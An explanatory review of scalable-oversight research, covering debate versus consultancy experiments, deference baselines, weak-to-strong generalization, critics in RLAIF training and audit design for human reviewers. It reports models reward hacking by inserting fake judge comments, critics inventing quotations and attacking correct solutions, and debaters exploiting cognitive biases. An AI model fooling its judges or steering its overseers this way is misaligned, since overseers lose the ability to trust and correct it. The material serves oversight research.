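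Debate is less promising when a false claim rests on a very long argument, because the opponent may not find the broken step. The original theory assumed that an honest debater could carry out a number of steps that grows exponentially with the size of the problem. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents versions of debate in which the honest side needs only a polynomial number of steps, even against a dishonest side that can carry out exponentially many. For a problem of size 100, that could mean 100² steps (ten thousand) instead of 2¹⁰⁰ (about a million trillion trillion). But in these versions an algorithm checks the debate and consults a person only a few times, so the proofs don't show how well a person would judge a whole debate.

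Experimenters usually compare debate with consultancy, in which one AI argues for one answer and the judge can question it. They normally assign the answer so that the consultant is right half the time. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that anyone deciding whether to accept a single model's answer is in much the same position as the judge in consultancy. The reviewer is also in that position, except that her AI chooses its own answer and is right far more than half the time.

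### Testing oversight on people who know less

To test a method, researchers need questions that the judge can't answer but someone else can. Sandwiching, which Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021, puts an AI between two groups of people. Non-experts, who know less than the AI, try to get reliable answers from it without expert help. Experts, who know more than the AI, then grade the answers. If the experts find mistakes in answers the non-experts were confident about, the method has failed in a way that nobody would have noticed if the AI had outperformed everyone.

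In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) ran a simplified version that used published answer keys instead of the experts. Participants chatted with an AI about multiple-choice exam questions, or about a 5,000-word story that they had five minutes to read.

| | Exam questions | Story questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People alone | 57% | 49% |
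| AI alone, asked directly | 57% | 59% |
| AI alone, with the best prompting | 66% | 67% |
| People with the AI | 75% | 77% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90% | 94% |

People working with the AI did better than people or the AI alone. On the exam questions, their average confidence rose from 54% to 80%, so they went from slightly underconfident to slightly overconfident. The study had only ten participants, and the researchers excluded two of them because they scored too well without help to count as non-experts.

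### Why plain deference is the baseline

Participants described ways of cross-examining the AI, such as restarting the conversation to see whether its answer changed. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, reanalysed the conversations and suggest a simpler explanation for much of the gain. On the exam questions, people may have given their own answer when they knew it and accepted the AI's when they didn't.

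A rough calculation shows that this could be enough. With four options per question, someone who knows 43% of the answers and guesses the rest will score about 57%, as the participants did alone. If she takes the AI's answer to the other 57% of the questions, and it is right on 57% of those, her score is

0.43 + 0.57 × 0.57 = 0.75

which is what people achieved with the AI. The calculation assumes that the AI does equally well on the questions she knows and the ones she doesn't.

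Recchia and colleagues found that longer conversations went with worse results. Participants sent an average of 4.5 messages before a right answer and 5.6 before a wrong one, and a second set of data showed a larger gap. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because people probably ask more about hard questions, which they would get wrong more often anyway. The story questions showed no such pattern. For those questions, the same calculation gives 72%, but people achieved 77%. Participants could ask the AI for a quotation and then find it in the story, so some of that gain probably came from real checking.

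An overseer who answers the questions she knows and defers to the AI on the rest can outscore the AI alone only while she knows things it doesn't.

This is why a method should be compared with plain deference. In an ordinary consultancy experiment, someone who accepts everything the consultant argues for will be right half the time, and a method can beat that without being much use. But an overseer whose AI is right 75% of the time can score 75% by accepting every answer. A method that leaves her at 73% takes up her time and makes her less accurate than deferring would. A fairer comparison is open consultancy, in which the AI argues for the answer it chose. Recchia and colleagues knew of no published experiment in which any method had beaten open consultancy with human judges and a leading model.

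An overseer who always defers to the AI never catches its mistakes. A method that does only as well as deference on average could still be worth using if it caught the most harmful errors, or if the AI might be steering the overseer.

### Two attempts to beat deference

In their first study, Recchia and colleagues gave 192 people four questions each, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of an invented language called Lojban. Each question had two possible answers. The AI was an OpenAI model from 2023, and participants knew it was usually right. It had answered exactly three of each person's four questions correctly when the researchers asked it directly. Participants gave a probability for each answer, talked to the AI, and then gave new probabilities. Half of them first read the AI's arguments for both answers, which is similar to a very short debate.

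Participants' accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, still below the AI's 75%. Final accuracy was 69% for those who saw no prepared arguments and 73% for those who saw arguments for both sides. That difference could be due to chance, but people who saw both sides did clearly better on the questions the AI had got wrong.

Participants reached the right answer on 72 of the 192 questions that the AI had got wrong, but they missed about 100 of the 576 that it had got right. In 20 of the 72 cases, the AI gave the right answer when the participant asked. In 40, the participant caught it contradicting itself or pieced the answer together from several replies. Looking for contradictions is a reasonable tactic with an AI that gives inconsistent answers, but it would fail with one that was consistently wrong or good at lying.

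Reading both sides also made people more cautious. If an AI is right three times in four and its mistakes are independent of the overseer's, the overseer should multiply the odds on its answer by three. Participants who saw no prepared arguments multiplied the odds by about five on average, while those who saw both sides multiplied them by about 2.9. But the group that saw both sides ended with less accurate probabilities, measured by squared error, because the other group had put more confidence in an AI that was usually right.

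The second study gave people more time and let them search the web. Each of 106 freelancers answered 48 questions, spending about twenty minutes on each question after seeing GPT-4's answer and argument. Half of them also received a list, written by GPT-4, of things to look up to check its answer.

| | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| AI's answer and research guidance | 73% |
| AI's answer only | 74% |
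| No AI, web search only (10 people) | 73% |
| Always accepting the AI's answer | 75% |

The guidance didn't help, perhaps because experts thought only about 40% of its suggestions were likely to be useful. More worryingly, both groups became more confident in the AI's answer after their research, even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour evidence for what one already believes. A wrong argument usually contains some true statements, and someone who confirms one of them may feel she has confirmed the conclusion. The reviewer can guard against this by first looking for facts that would prove the AI wrong.

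### Who gets talked out of the right answer?

An average can hide some people becoming more accurate while others become less so, so researchers need to know what each person thought beforehand. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. The participants judged factual claims about COVID-19 before and after talking to two copies of GPT-4o (debate) or one (consultancy). Debate raised their accuracy from 63% to 70%, while consultancy barely changed it (61% to 60%).

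The consultancy sessions included 223 contradictions. Participants switched 75% of the time when the consultant was right and they were wrong, but they still switched 51% of the time when the consultant was wrong and they were right.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, collected one judgement from each of 507 people on scientific topics that few people know well. They first asked about a general belief, such as whether anyone has ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft, and split participants by whether their answer was right. Participants then chose between two specific statements, for instance about American policy on supersonic flight in the 1970s, before and after a debate or consultancy with Claude Opus 4.5.

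Among the 92 people who judged a debate on the statement they were asked about, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Among the 80 in consultancy, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, although average confidence rose from 57% to 73%. The debate group had more room to improve, and with samples this small the gap between the final scores could be due to chance. The share of people who gave up a right answer is more convincing evidence. The table gives this share for both experiments. For the COVID-19 study, it counts only participants with mainstream views.

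| | Began wrong, ended right | Began right, ended wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Carro and colleagues, debate | 35% (19 of 54) | 11% (4 of 38) |
| Carro and colleagues, consultancy | 41% (16 of 39) | 44% (18 of 41) |
| Rahman and colleagues, debate | 43% | 13% |
| Rahman and colleagues, consultancy | 42% | 36% |

Debate corrected people who began wrong about as often as consultancy did, even though the consultant was arguing for the wrong answer half the time. The big difference was among people who began right, who were much less likely to give up their answer after a debate. (Among the COVID-19 sceptics, the two methods didn't differ clearly.)

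In the study by Carro and colleagues, people who began with the wrong general belief gained the most from debate. Their accuracy rose from 20% to 44%, which is still worse than a coin toss.

### When a debate leaves the overseer unpersuaded

These figures suggest that a reviewer could do worse by judging a debate than by deferring to the AI. Suppose her AI is right in 83% of contradictions, as in the example with independent mistakes, and she responds like the mainstream participants in the COVID-19 study. They switched to a consultant's answer 78% of the time when the consultant was right and they were wrong, and 61% of the time when the consultant was wrong and they were right.

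| What she does after a contradiction | How often she ends up right |
| --- | --- |
| Accepts the AI's answer | 83% |
| Hears the AI's case and decides | 71% |
| Hears a debate and decides | 51% |

Debate would beat hearing the AI alone only if the AI was right in fewer than about 58% of contradictions. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) found a similar trade-off with AI judges. The judges did slightly better with consultancy (hearing one AI alone) than with debate when the stronger AI chose the right side, but much worse when it chose the wrong side.

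The reviewer has a track record to rely on, which the participants in these experiments did not, so she should treat her reaction to the debate as further evidence rather than let the debate settle the question by itself. Among the mainstream participants, a debate changed the minds of 43% of those who were wrong and 13% of those who were right. If the debate changes her mind, she should multiply the odds that the AI is right by 43 ÷ 13, or about 3.3. If it doesn't, she should multiply them by 57 ÷ 87, or about 0.66.

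| | Before the debate | If it persuades her | If it doesn't |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| She is sure the AI is honest | 0.83 | 0.94 | 0.76 |
| She gives steering a 10% chance | 0.60 | 0.83 | 0.49 |

If the AI is honest, the overseer should side with it even when she finds the second AI, its opponent in the debate, more convincing. The debate then changes only how confident she should be, which matters only if her credence is near the threshold for holding or releasing the change. If she suspects the AI is steering her, the debate can also change which side she should take. Debate is therefore most useful when she can't rely on the AI's track record. This assumes that the second AI argues sincerely and isn't steering her the same way.

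A single AI's argument tells her less. By the same method, being persuaded by a consultant would raise her 0.83 only to 0.86.

### Panels and AI judges

In their analysis, Carro and colleagues also combined the votes of participants who had read the same debate, in groups of three whose members never met. Majority voting raised accuracy from 43.1% to 62.5%, and weighting each vote by the person's confidence raised it from 45.8% to 65.3%.

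Much of a panel's advantage over a single judge comes from majority voting itself. If three people make their mistakes independently, the majority is right about 63% of the time when each person is right 59% of the time, but only about 41% of the time when each is right 44% of the time. Voting therefore can't be relied on to correct a panel whose members mostly start with the same wrong belief. In the experiment, weighted votes by such panels were right 44% of the time after the debate.

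When participants discussed a debate in small groups, their accuracy didn't improve (it went from 63% to 62%), but their average confidence rose from 66% to 71%.

Even the best of these results is worse than deferring to an AI. Claude Sonnet 4, a weaker model than the one that argued in the debates, was right about 85% of the time on the same kind of question before any debate. A participant who accepted its answer would probably have done much better than the weighted vote.

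Debate had mixed results for the AI judges. GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, though that drop could be chance. Gemma 3, a much smaller model, fell from 72% to 48%. When Carro and colleagues instructed models to start from a wrong belief, Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 4% to 20% and Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 13% to 8%. A model told to believe something isn't necessarily a good stand-in for a person who is honestly mistaken, especially since the instructions also told it to change its view if the arguments were strong enough.

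Weak judges may do better if the two AI systems try to settle their differences instead of trying to win. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) found that this approach beat debate by 6.3% on average with the weakest AI judge but lost by 3.7% and 2.8% with two stronger ones. Its explanation is that a weak judge can follow an agreement reached step by step more easily than a debate between two clever advocates, while a strong judge learns from the debate. An overseer should still be careful with such an agreement, because two AI systems often make the same mistakes.

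### Can rhetoric win a debate?

Debate favours the truth only if judges respond to the substance of each side's arguments. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) tested this with detective stories whose culprits were known. Each of 369 people read one debate between an AI accusing the culprit and an AI accusing an innocent suspect. In most debates, the researchers had rewritten one side's speeches to exploit a common bias, for example by adding jargon, padding or logical fallacies.

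The rewriting moved verdicts towards that side by 8.6 percentage points, whether or not the side was accusing the right person. Only 30% of participants correctly identified which side had used such tactics, and those who did were less likely to vote for it. The effect may be exaggerated, because the researchers kept only rewrites that had swayed at least one AI judge. They also told the AI systems which tactics to use, so the experiment doesn't show that debaters would learn them on their own.

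Participants were right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% of the time when it spoke second. Speaking order may not explain the difference, because there were only four stories and the truthful side always spoke first in the same two, which may have been easier to solve.

Participants who explained their verdict by pointing to physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the rest. They may have been better judges to begin with, but it would do the reviewer no harm to follow their example and check which line of code each speech cites.

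### Why the experiments disagree

The studies set up the contest between judge and AI in different ways.

| | What the AI had that the judge lacked | Starting opinions | Who chose the AI's side |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Recchia and colleagues | Specialist knowledge | A probability for each answer | The AI |
| Rahman and colleagues | Reference sources | An answer and a confidence rating | The researchers |
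| Carro and colleagues | Scientific knowledge | A general belief, then an answer | The researchers |
| Liu and colleagues | The full detective story | Not recorded | The researchers |

Debate tends to do best when the AI systems can see decisive evidence that the judge can't. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) let debaters read a text that the judge couldn't see, and found that debate clearly beat consultancy. Judges became more accurate as debaters became more skilled, but less accurate as consultants did. Many mistakes in the consultancies happened because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence, which is harder when an opponent can point to it. Hidden evidence isn't enough if it is ambiguous, as in the detective stories, where both sides could build a case from the same facts.

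When nothing is hidden from the judge, the benefit of debate often disappears. Kenton and colleagues found that on such questions AI judges did about as well by answering directly as by judging a debate. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) compared debate with a consultancy in which nobody forced the AI to argue for a wrong answer. According to Carro and colleagues, that study found that debate helped only when the debaters were better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. Code review falls in between. The reviewer can open any file, but in a large program she won't read most of them, so an opponent who can direct her to the right line shows her something she would have missed.

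Starting opinions matter because a method can correct only the mistakes people already make. Carro and colleagues chose unfamiliar topics and recruited roughly equal numbers of people with right and wrong general beliefs, so their debate group started below 50% accuracy. The participants in the COVID-19 study started above 60% and often had strong views. Those who began with little confidence were the easiest to mislead. Of these, 41% abandoned a right answer after a consultancy, compared with 12% after a debate.

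The optimistic and pessimistic results probably conflict mainly because the studies differ in how the AI's side is chosen. If researchers assign the consultant a wrong answer half the time, deference is useless and debate looks good by comparison. If the AI chooses its own side and is right 75% of the time, as in the studies by Recchia and colleagues, it is hard to do better than deferring.

Assigning sides may also make wrong answers too easy to spot. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) found that models argued more persuasively for positions that matched their own beliefs, at least in front of AI judges. An AI may therefore defend an honest mistake better than a falsehood that researchers told it to defend. Most of the wrong answers an overseer meets in practice will be honest mistakes, so experiments with assigned sides may underestimate how often an AI will talk her out of a right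 answer.

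## How should an oversight system be built around disagreements?

A reviewer who handles a contradiction badly makes one bad decision, but if a company trains the next version of the AI on thousands of her verdicts, her mistakes can affect every later case. The company therefore has to decide which verdicts to train on and which disagreements to investigate. It also needs a way to find mistakes that nobody noticed.

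### When verdicts become training data

Suppose the company trains its AI to match the reviewer's final verdicts. As before, she is right on 80% of changes, the AI is right on 95%, and their mistakes are independent. If she always keeps her own verdict when they disagree, 20 of every 100 labels are wrong, including 19 where she overrode a correct AI. An AI that learned to match these labels perfectly would fall from 95% accuracy to 80%.

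If she always accepts the AI's verdict, only five labels are wrong, but all five are the AI's own mistakes marked as correct. The harm can grow if the company uses reinforcement learning, which makes an AI more likely to produce whatever earns a reward. Suppose she accepts a short, plain report of a nonexistent flaw 30% of the time, and a long, confident one 60% of the time. The long report is just as wrong but earns a reward twice as often, so the AI learns to write long, confident reports. Researchers call it reward hacking when an AI learns to exploit errors in the reward instead of getting better at the task. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Wen, Zhong and colleagues showing that training on human feedback can encourage convincing but factually flawed answers.

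*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* treats wrongful acceptance as the worse mistake, because it rewards flawed reasoning, while wrongful rejection only withholds a reward from good reasoning. That makes sense when the AI writes a program or a proof, which can go wrong in many ways. But when the AI gives a yes/no verdict, penalising the right answer amounts to rewarding the wrong one, so wrongful rejection is just as harmful.

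### Can a model do better than its labels?

An AI trained on labels that include mistakes can end up more accurate than the labels. If the reviewer's correct verdicts fit what the AI has already learned about code, and her mistakes follow no pattern it can easily learn, it may learn the task without the mistakes.

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested this at OpenAI by using a small model in place of the human overseer. They trained the small model on correct answers and had it label new questions. Then they trained a much larger model, from the GPT-4 family, on those labels. Finally, they trained the larger model on correct answers to find out how well it could do. They measured success by

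share of the gap recovered = (student − supervisor) ÷ (ceiling − supervisor)

where each term is an accuracy. If the supervisor is right 60% of the time, the student 75%, and a student trained on correct answers 90%, the student has recovered half the gap.

The student nearly always did better than its supervisor. On 22 language tasks, the largest students often recovered more than half the gap. In chess, students recovered up to about 40% when they were close in size to their supervisor, but almost nothing when the supervisor was very small. On predicting which ChatGPT answers people prefer, students usually recovered only about 10%. This is the most worrying result, because companies use models trained on that task to score their chatbots' answers during training.

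Students often agreed with their supervisors on more questions than the supervisors got right, so they must have copied some mistakes. When the student was much larger than the supervisor, its accuracy often rose early in training and then fell as it fitted the supervisor's labels more closely. More labels may make this worse. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) cites large experiments in which adding labelled examples eventually eliminated the student's advantage. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) proves that, under certain assumptions, a student can beat its supervisor by at least as much as the two disagree. Some disagreement after training can therefore be a good sign.

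Burns and colleagues reduced the copying by training the student partly on its own confident answers, even where the labels contradicted them. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the typical share of the gap recovered on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. But the method can lower the student's accuracy if the student is confidently wrong. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Huang and Li, 2025) tested it on a set of yes/no questions with a supervisor that was right 65% of the time. The student reached only 62%, compared with 66% when trained on the labels alone. It reached 69% when Lang and colleagues first trained it to predict whether it knew an answer and used its own answer only when it probably did. That was still far below the 90% it could reach with correct labels.

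Another approach is to work out which labels to trust. In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) used questions with known answers to train a small network to predict, from the supervisor's internal activity, whether its label was right. They kept only the labels the network rated most reliable. On general knowledge, one student model gained 96% as much from these labels as from correct ones, compared with 12% from labels chosen at random. The method worked less well when the task format changed, for example from multiple-choice questions to chess puzzles. A company can't inspect a human reviewer's internal activity, but it could use past audits to estimate which of her verdicts to trust, based on the topic and how sure she was.

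In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine Claude agents search for better methods. On a task about which chat answers people prefer, two human researchers had recovered 23% of the gap in seven days. The agents reached 97% within five more days. One of their methods gave very little weight to examples where the supervisor's label conflicted with a signal inside the student, since at least one of the two had to be wrong. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the agents' best method also recovered 94% of the gap in mathematics and 47% in coding, but a trial on Claude Sonnet 4 produced no significant improvement. The agents could also score their ideas against correct answers as often as they liked, which an overseer can't do on questions whose answers nobody knows.

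Human mistakes may also be easier to copy than a small model's. Burns and colleagues point out that future AI systems will probably know in detail how people behave, so they may easily predict what the overseer would say. Mistakes that follow a pattern are especially dangerous. For example, a reviewer who is always suspicious of junior programmers' code may teach the AI to look at the author's name. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) analyses how the method can fail when the data contain misleading correlations like this.

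### Adding a critic during training

A company can also use a second AI as the judge and train on its verdicts, which is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback, or RLAIF. Kenton and colleagues tested whether a critic makes such a judge harder to fool. They trained a model similar to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition-style mathematics problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as an unchanging judge. In the baseline, the model wrote a solution, the judge assessed it eight times, and the reward was the share of favourable verdicts. In the debate version, the model also played a critic that argued against the solution and was rewarded for the share of unfavourable verdicts. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure accuracy.

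In the baseline, the reward kept rising while accuracy fell. The model learned to add fake comments from the judge or a critic to its solutions, and was doing so about 90% of the time when training was 30% complete. The judge's assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

With the critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed close to that level, instead of peaking at 72.6% and then declining. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate recovered about 45% of the gap from 72.6%. Avoiding the decline matters more than the small gain in peak accuracy, because a company without correct answers wouldn't know when to stop training.

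But the critic can also learn to fool the judge. In early trials without a word limit, its critiques grew longer and it soon won on almost every problem. Kenton and colleagues think this probably happens by default. They prevented it by limiting critiques to between 50 and 150 words, which also left less room to explain subtle errors. The critic learned to attack correct solutions even when instructed to confirm them, because winning earned it more reward. With a weaker judge, the critic often invented quotations from the solution, though letting the solver reply helped the judge stay accurate.

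The judge and the model it assessed were also similar systems, so the results may not apply to people overseeing a much more capable AI. The results may not apply to questions without clear answers either, because a judge may find it harder to tell persuasive arguments from sound ones.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* measured how accurately a weaker model, the judge, labels a stronger model's answers. A company could use those labels as rewards, though the study itself trained no models. The stronger model attempted programming problems or visual logic puzzles and defended its answers. In the debate version, a critic could agree or disagree with each answer. The study tested five pairs of models in four formats. In 14 of the 20 combinations, the judge endorsed a wrong answer in at least 70% of its errors.

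With one pair of Gemini models, about three in eight of the stronger model's answers were wrong. The judge endorsed nearly half of those wrong answers when it was given only the stronger model's defence, but less than a quarter when there was also a critic. With the critic, it didn't reject any correct answers.

Debate clearly helped in three of the five pairs. It raised the judge's score by 14 to 16 points out of 100, on a measure that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers, though a simpler prompt halved the gain for one pair. Debate made no clear difference in the other two pairs, where the critic was no better than the judge at spotting wrong answers. The judges in those pairs also checked less themselves when a critic was involved. One critic correctly pointed out that a program failed when the input was zero, but the judge dismissed this by describing a special rule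 for zero that the program didn't contain.

A company can test for both problems in advance by measuring whether the critic is more accurate than the judge and whether the judge checks what the critic writes. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal later added mathematics problems in *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026) and concluded that the judge needs a minimum ability. They also found that a single critique was about as useful as a longer exchange, which makes the method cheaper. This result applies to labelling answers, but longer exchanges may still be worthwhile in training.

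### Which disagreements deserve human time?

The cases where a person and the AI differ most are not always the most useful ones to send to the person, because a large difference may be easy to predict. If the AI always rates a code change's risk three points higher than a reviewer would, the company can subtract three without asking her. Her opinion is more useful on login code, where the company can't predict whether the AI's rating will be one point above or below hers, and one point often decides whether it releases the change.

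Tan, Sagan and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Humans Step In?*, turn this into a rule for choosing which parts of a judgement to ask a person about. In its simplest form, the value of asking about one part is

(effect on the final judgement)² × (variation in the person's view that the AI can't predict)

The researchers tested the rule on 3,408 papers submitted to a machine learning conference. AI models rated each paper on ten aspects, such as originality and clarity, to predict the average score from human reviewers. With one AI model, adding human judgements on the three most valuable aspects gave an average error of 0.475 points on a ten-point scale, compared with 0.481 for human judgements on all ten. When the researchers could ask about only two aspects, choosing those with the largest expected disagreement made the error 0.08 to 0.14 points larger than following the rule did.

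These figures are probably optimistic, because a language model extracted the human judgements from finished reviews, and the scores to be predicted came from the same reviews. The rule also never selected ethics, which fewer than 4% of reviews mentioned. Tan and colleagues therefore suggest that organisations decide in advance which aspects people must always judge. A software company might require human judgement on any change that affects payments.

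Disagreements over yes/no verdicts are all the same size, so the company can instead rank them by how much a check would save, as in the earlier choice between releasing and holding a change.

### How many audits are enough?

If experts check only the most important disagreements, the company won't learn who is right in the ordinary ones. Experts also need to check a random sample of disagreements, and the AI shouldn't be able to tell which ones they will check.

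Suppose the company wants to know whether the AI wins 60% of disagreements or only 50%. By convention, researchers accept a 5% risk of seeing a difference when there is none, and want an 80% chance of detecting a real one. If the true rate is 50%, the share of wins in *n* audits typically varies by 0.5/√*n*. If it is 60%, it varies by about 0.49/√*n*. To keep the false alarm risk at 5%, the cutoff must be 1.96 of the first units above 50%. For an 80% chance of detection, 60% must be another 0.84 of the second units above the cutoff. The two distances must add up to the difference of 0.10:

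1.96 × 0.5/√*n* + 0.84 × 0.49/√*n* = 0.10

This gives *n* = 194, and the company would conclude that the AI is better if it won at least 111. The required *n* depends heavily on how far the true rate is from 50%.

| AI's true win rate | Audited disagreements needed |
| --- | --- |
| 55% | About 780 |
| 60% | 194 |
| 70% | About 47 |
| 83% | Fewer than 20 |

If the reviewer and the AI disagree on 23% of changes, both must judge about 840 changes to produce 194 disagreements. If each audit takes a specialist a day, auditing those disagreements will take most of a working year. The company would need about twice as many audits to get separate answers for flaws the AI reports and flaws it dismisses.

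The reviewer can start using the audit's results before all 194 are in. If the AI has won 30 of the first 50, a uniform prior gives about a 92% chance that it wins more than half the time. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, she should side with the AI while the audit continues.

The company should also set aside some audited cases and never train on them. If the AI's reward rises while its accuracy on those cases falls, it is probably learning to exploit the reward, and training should stop. Burns and colleagues used correct answers to choose when to stop training, and on language tasks this recovered about 15 percentage points more of the gap than training to the end.

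The audits also require cases that both parties have judged. If a company normally gives each case to only one of them, as the radiology calculations supported, it should still have both judge a few randomly chosen cases.

### Checking the agreements too

Auditing only the disagreements can make an AI look better than it is. In the earlier example with overlapping mistakes, the AI was right in 16 of 17 disagreements, but the reviewer agreed with four of its five mistakes. Those four would enter the training data as verdicts that both parties had confirmed.

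Tan and colleagues recommend full human reviews of a random sample of cases, partly because an AI tends to repeat the same errors across cases, though they didn't test this. A small sample can reveal a serious problem. If 4.8% of agreements are wrong, as in the example, checking 60 of them gives a 95% chance of finding at least one mistake. If 1.3% are wrong, the chance is 54%. The audits should use people or tests that are unlikely to miss the same errors as the reviewer and the AI.

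Uzunoğlu and colleagues found that agreement was also a poor way to select training data. All eight student models they trained on general knowledge did worse when trained only on labels that two weak models agreed on than when trained on labels the researchers' network rated as reliable.

### Panels of varied judges

Averaging several verdicts cancels out random mistakes but not shared ones. Kenton and colleagues averaged eight assessments of each solution, but the model still learned to fool the judge, because all eight came from the same judge.

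If every pair of judges has errors with correlation *r*, then *n* equally accurate judges reduce the random error in an average as much as

*n* ÷ [1 + (*n* − 1)*r*]

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.60, which the AI safety study found between Sonnet and Gemini, three judges are worth about 1.4 independent judges, and ten are worth about 1.6. A person and one model, with the correlation of 0.41 from the same study, are also worth about 1.4. So a company that already uses one model may gain as much from adding a person as from adding two more models, if they are all about equally accurate. A person costs far more, and a varied panel is no improvement if its extra members are much worse judges.

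Adding advisers with the same role may not help either. When *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* gave the judge a second AI that defended its own answer, the judge did no better with one pair of models and worse with another.

### Asking for the human verdict first

The company can hide the AI's answer until the reviewer has recorded her own. This doesn't clearly make people more accurate, but it lets the company store both her first and final verdicts, so it can find wrongful acceptances and keep them out of the training data.

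The drawback is that she must review every change fully, including those the AI could have handled alone. Doing this for a random tenth of the changes would be less work. If the company handles 1,000 changes a month, that would produce about 23 disagreements a month, and collecting 194 would take more than eight months.

### Breaking a claim into parts

A reviewer who can't judge a long security report may still be able to check whether one function tests the length of its input. Such narrow claims can also help AI judges. In one case from *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, a judge ran a faulty program on the sample inputs and accepted it. When the critic pointed out that the program allowed a mathematically impossible total, the judge built a new test and found the failure.

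Dividing an answer into numbered steps may not be enough. Kenton and colleagues tried this with a length limit on each step and no critic. The model's accuracy peaked lower than the baseline's and then fell faster. They suspect the format took effort away from the mathematics.

Small errors also add up. If a report depends on ten steps, and the reviewer judges each one correctly 95% of the time, she has only a 60% chance of judging all ten correctly, assuming her mistakes are independent. A critic can save her much of the checking by identifying the step most likely to be wrong. She should still consider what the steps leave out, because every step can be correct even if the report omits a relevant fact, such as a setting that blocks outside access.
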